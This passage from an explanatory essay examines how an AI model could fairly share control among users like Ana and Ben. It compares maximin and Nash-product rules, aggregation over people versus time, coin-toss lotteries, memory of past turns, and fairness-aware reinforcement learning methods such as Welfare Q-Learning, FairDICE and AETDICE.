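Suppose Ana and Ben share a control panel with four settings that only one person can use at a time. Whoever has the panel has 2 bits of empowerment, and the other has 0. The assistant can alternate between them or give Ana the panel permanently. If the rule applies to each moment, the lowest score and the product are always 0 (with baselines of zero), so maximin and the Nash product rank the two options equally. Leximin doesn't break the tie, since the scores at every moment are 2 and 0 under both options. If the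 rule applies to averages over time, alternating gives each person 1 bit, while the monopoly gives Ana 2 and Ben 0, so maximin and the Nash product both rank alternating higher. The sum is 2 bits in every case, because the order of adding across people and periods doesn't matter.

However, averages over a whole life ignore the order of events. If Ana has the panel for 40 years and Ben for the next 40, their averages are the same as if they had swapped every hour. Ben has good reason to object to waiting 40 years, since he may die before his turn. Averaging over a shorter period, such as a week, would allow hourly turns and rule out the 40-year wait. The right period depends on how long a person can reasonably go without control, which is shorter for a door lock than for a meeting room.

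### People first or time first

Heitzig and Potham have to choose an order too, because their formula for P, with its inequality aversion parameter ξ, covers only a single moment. They combine people first, which gives a value of P for each period, and then combine the periods:

L = −log2 E[(Σ γ^u × 2^(−ηP))^ρ], summed over all periods u from now on

Here γ makes later periods count for less, η sets the aversion to uneven power over time, ρ sets the aversion to uncertainty, and E is the expected value. An appendix describes the opposite order. It combines each person's own periods into a lifetime score Lₕ, using the same formula with the person's score I in place of P, and then combines people:

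L′ = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξLₕ), summed over all people h

In the panel example with two periods, no discounting and η = ρ = 1, one person has 2 bits and the other has 0 in every period. If the assistant combines people first, it doesn't matter who has which, so turns and monopoly always tie. If it combines time first, Ben's penalties under the monopoly add up to 1 + 1 = 2 and Ana's to 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. With turns, each person's penalties add up to 1.25. The formula then raises each person's total to the power ξ before adding. Lower scores are better, so with ξ = 2, turns (2 × 1.25² = 3.125) beat the monopoly (0.5² + 2² = 4.25).

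| ξ | People first: monopoly | People first: turns | Time first: monopoly | Time first: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 4.25 | 3.125 |

Heitzig and Potham don't give this example, but the figures follow from their equations. Their alternative ranks taking turns above the monopoly only if ξ is above 1. At ξ = 1, the value in their simulation, the two orders amount to the same formula, and below 1 the alternative ranks the monopoly higher.

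If handovers waste a little time, so that a turn is worth 1.9 bits instead of 2, the tie breaks against Ben: the people-first order ranks the monopoly above taking turns, whatever the value of ξ. With ξ = 2, the time-first order ranks taking turns higher until each turn is worth less than about 1.13 bits.

Heitzig and Potham describe their reasons for combining people first as mostly pragmatic:

- P measures how much power people have at present, which helps in comparing generations, or humanity with AI.
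- The assistant can treat each period's penalty as a reward (with the sign reversed) and use standard learning methods.
- Designers could use P and L as a limit on an assistant that otherwise serves its current user, for example by forbidding actions that would reduce people's combined power in the long run.
- Applied economists who study growth and climate change usually combine people first, although welfare philosophers more often combine time first.

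None of these reasons counts against taking turns. The one about learning carries the most weight, for reasons that will become clear below.

The tie also depends on scoring each period separately. Goal-attainment power includes goals that a person can reach later, so if the assistant's model includes Ben's coming turn, he has some power while he waits. Suppose each period of delay reduces his chance of reaching each of four goals by a tenth. With the reliability exponent ζ at 2, he has about 1.7 bits when his turn is one period away, and the people-first order then ranks turns higher as well. Each further period of waiting removes another 0.3 bits, so his power falls from 2 bits to zero after about seven periods. As long as the assistant really gives Ben his turn, the discount therefore does roughly what a weekly average would do, since a short wait lowers his power only a little and a very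 long wait counts as having no control.

### Tossing a coin for control

Some kinds of control can't be shared even by taking turns. Suppose the assistant has to permanently give either Ana or Ben a machine worth 4 bits, leaving the other with 0. If it tosses a coin, each can expect 2 bits, and the product of their expected scores is 2 × 2 = 4. But one of them ends up with 0 bits whichever way the coin lands, so the expected product is 0. Maximin has the same problem, because the lowest expected score is 2 but the lowest score after the toss is always 0. A rule applied to outcomes therefore scores the coin toss the same as giving the machine to Ana.

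In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi. One policy gives a benefit to the first person for certain, and the other gives each person an even chance of it. Adding up expected utilities makes the two policies equally good. Diamond thought the lottery was better because it gives the second person a fair chance, and he argued that a society may reasonably care about how it chooses as well as the result.

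But the loser still ends up with nothing. Fan and colleagues want to avoid calling a policy fair if it is unfair every time and only balances out on average. In their example, a lottery gives one of two users 1 unit and the other 0, while a safe policy gives both slightly less than half a unit. The lottery has the higher product of expected rewards, so a rule that maximizes this product selects it. Applied to the machine, the same rule would select a coin toss for 4 bits over giving Ana and Ben 1.9 bits each for certain, because the toss gives each an expected 2 bits, and 2 × 2 = 4 is more than 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. That seems a poor choice if the result is permanent.

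Diamond's case is compatible with this one because Diamond compares the lottery with an outright award to one person, where someone loses either way, while Fan and colleagues compare it with a division in which nobody loses. An assistant could rank policies by the expected product and use the product of expected scores only to break ties. It would then choose 1.9 bits each if possible, and otherwise toss the coin.

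The disagreement also shrinks when the decision comes up often. If the assistant tosses a coin in each of n periods to decide who gets the 4 bits, then multiplies the two people's averages over time, the expected product is 4 − 4/n, which is 0 for one toss, 2 for two and 3.96 for a hundred. The distinction therefore matters a great deal for a permanent transfer of control and very little for a room that is free every hour.

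Heitzig and Potham's two orders also differ in how they treat chance. With one period and ξ = 2, combining people first gives both the coin toss and the outright award a penalty of 1.004. The time-first version takes the expected value inside each person's score, so the award's penalty is still 1.004 but the toss's falls to 0.564. Designers who adopt that version because they want people to take turns will also get a preference for lotteries.

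### Remembering who has had a turn

An assistant that values fair chances but looks only at the future would keep tossing the coin, unless it counted the chances people have already had. If Ana wins the first toss, handing her the machine gives expected scores of 4 for her and 0 for Ben, while tossing again gives 2 for each. The assistant would therefore toss again unless it counted the chance Ben had in the first toss.

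The same thing can happen with turns, because Heitzig and Potham's lifetime score only counts periods from the present onwards. Suppose the assistant looks two periods ahead, combines time first with ξ = 2, discounts the future slightly and finds that Ana uses the panel slightly better. Its best plan is a turn for Ana and then one for Ben. But it plans again each period and arrives at the same plan, so Ana gets every turn and Ben never gets the panel.

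Multiplying people's totals is awkward for most reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The rewards usually add up step by step, so the best way to continue from a situation doesn't depend on how the agent got there. When totals are multiplied, the best choice can depend on what each person has already received. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household with conflicting tastes. Who should get their favourite this week depends on who got it last week, even if the kitchen looks the same.

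They also show how much worse an agent can do without memory. Chance first gives 1 unit to one of n users. The agent then faces the same situation whoever received it, and can give 1 unit to everyone except one user of its choice. An agent that remembers leaves out the user who already has a unit, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. An agent without memory guesses right only once in n times and otherwise leaves someone with nothing, which makes the geometric mean 0. Its average geometric mean is therefore 1/n, or about 0.01 for a firm of 101 people. Yet if it picks at random, each user's expected total is exactly 1, so a rule applied to expected totals rates it as highly as the agent that remembers.

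*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same split with a two-step problem. Mixing two lopsided actions at random gives expected totals with a product of 25, but the product in any actual run is 9. A balanced action gives a product of 16 in every run. A rule applied to expected totals therefore picks the mixture, while a rule applied to actual totals picks the balanced action. If one user starts ahead, the rule for actual totals switches to an action that favours the other user.

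### How hard is it to learn a fair policy?

Applying the rule to actual outcomes also makes the computation harder. Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest expected Nash product (in its geometric-mean form) is APX-hard, so no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best result in every case unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Their proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a learning problem in which items arrive one at a time and the agent chooses who gets each one. Efficient methods do exist for the product of expected rewards, partly because a lottery lets the agent treat an indivisible item as if it could be split.

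Their own method, Welfare Q-Learning, gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation. Fan and colleagues change two things:

1. Each entry in the table is a list of estimates, with one number for each user.
2. Before acting, the agent adds these estimates to what each user has already received, and picks the action whose combined totals have the highest product.

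They prove that the table settles to fixed values. In one test, a simulated taxi could carry one passenger at a time and had to serve several routes, each counted as a user. Their method had the highest Nash product and the second-highest total. An agent with the best fixed weights for adding up the rewards had the highest total but the lowest product, because no set of weights made it serve every route. A taxi that used the same table but ignored past deliveries did worse than their method on both measures. Switching between routes at fixed intervals worked almost as well as remembering past deliveries, but did clearly worse in a second test where an agent had to collect three kinds of resources. Their method learned more slowly as the number of users rose.

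Mandal and Gan work with expected rewards instead, and ask how much an agent loses while it is still learning how its environment works. They measure regret, the total shortfall compared with the best fair policy over T episodes of H steps each. For maximin, their bound on regret doesn't depend on the number of people n. For the Nash product, it grows in proportion to n × H^(n+1), and they prove that some exponential growth in n is unavoidable. Much of this difference comes from the units, so it is a weaker argument for maximin than it seems. If each person can collect up to H units per episode, the product can be as large as H^n. Divided by that maximum, the bound grows only in proportion to n.

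Mandal and Gan's improved result for maximin is more relevant to taking turns. Their first measure adds up the lowest expected score in each episode, so it gives no credit for making up for a person's bad episode in the next one. Their second measure adds up each person's expected scores over all the episodes and takes the lowest total, which suits people who stay with the same assistant and care about the whole period. With the second measure, the bound improves by a factor of H. Their algorithm replaces the maximin problem with a series of ordinary additive problems by setting up a game between two learners. One puts more weight on whoever is doing badly, and the other tries to maximise the weighted sum.

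Later work has made such objectives usable with recorded data, which matters for an assistant that can't experiment freely on an office. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the first method for optimising nonlinear fairness rules directly from a fixed dataset. According to the replication study *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a single parameter moves the rule from the sum to the minimum, as in the radio engineers' family of objectives. FairDICE applies the rule only to expected totals.

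AETDICE extends this to actual totals. It adds each user's running total to the agent's description of the situation, and rewards each step by how much it raises the value of those totals. If the value is the base-2 logarithm of a user's total, going from 1 unit to 2 earns a reward of 1, while going from 8 to 9 earns 0.17. The step rewards then add up exactly to the value of the final totals, so standard learning methods work again.

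Kim and colleagues tested this with a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Over 100 episodes, the policy for actual totals served both groups every time. The policy for expected totals served only one group in each episode and balanced the groups across episodes. In one situation where the first group had already had three rides, the policy for actual totals switched to the second group, while the policy for expected totals kept serving the first. A setting between the two produced a mixture of both kinds of episode. In a separate maze test, the policy for expected totals collected more on average, but its results varied much more between runs. Kim and colleagues cite earlier advice to use expected totals for policies that run many times and actual totals for those that run once, which fits the arithmetic of the repeated coin toss.

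If each person's running total can take 11 values, an assistant that remembers these totals has to distinguish 121 versions of every situation for two people and about 10^105 for 101 people, so a real system would have to approximate. These experiments all used ordinary rewards, such as completed rides. An assistant that had to estimate everyone's empowerment at each step would have more to compute.

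Somebody also has to decide when the running totals start. If Ana and Ben have each built up 500 bits over the past year and Clara joins the firm with none, an assistant that maximises the product of these totals gives Clara every shared resource until she catches up. Counting only the past week would limit her priority to a few days and leave the assistant with far fewer possible totals to track.
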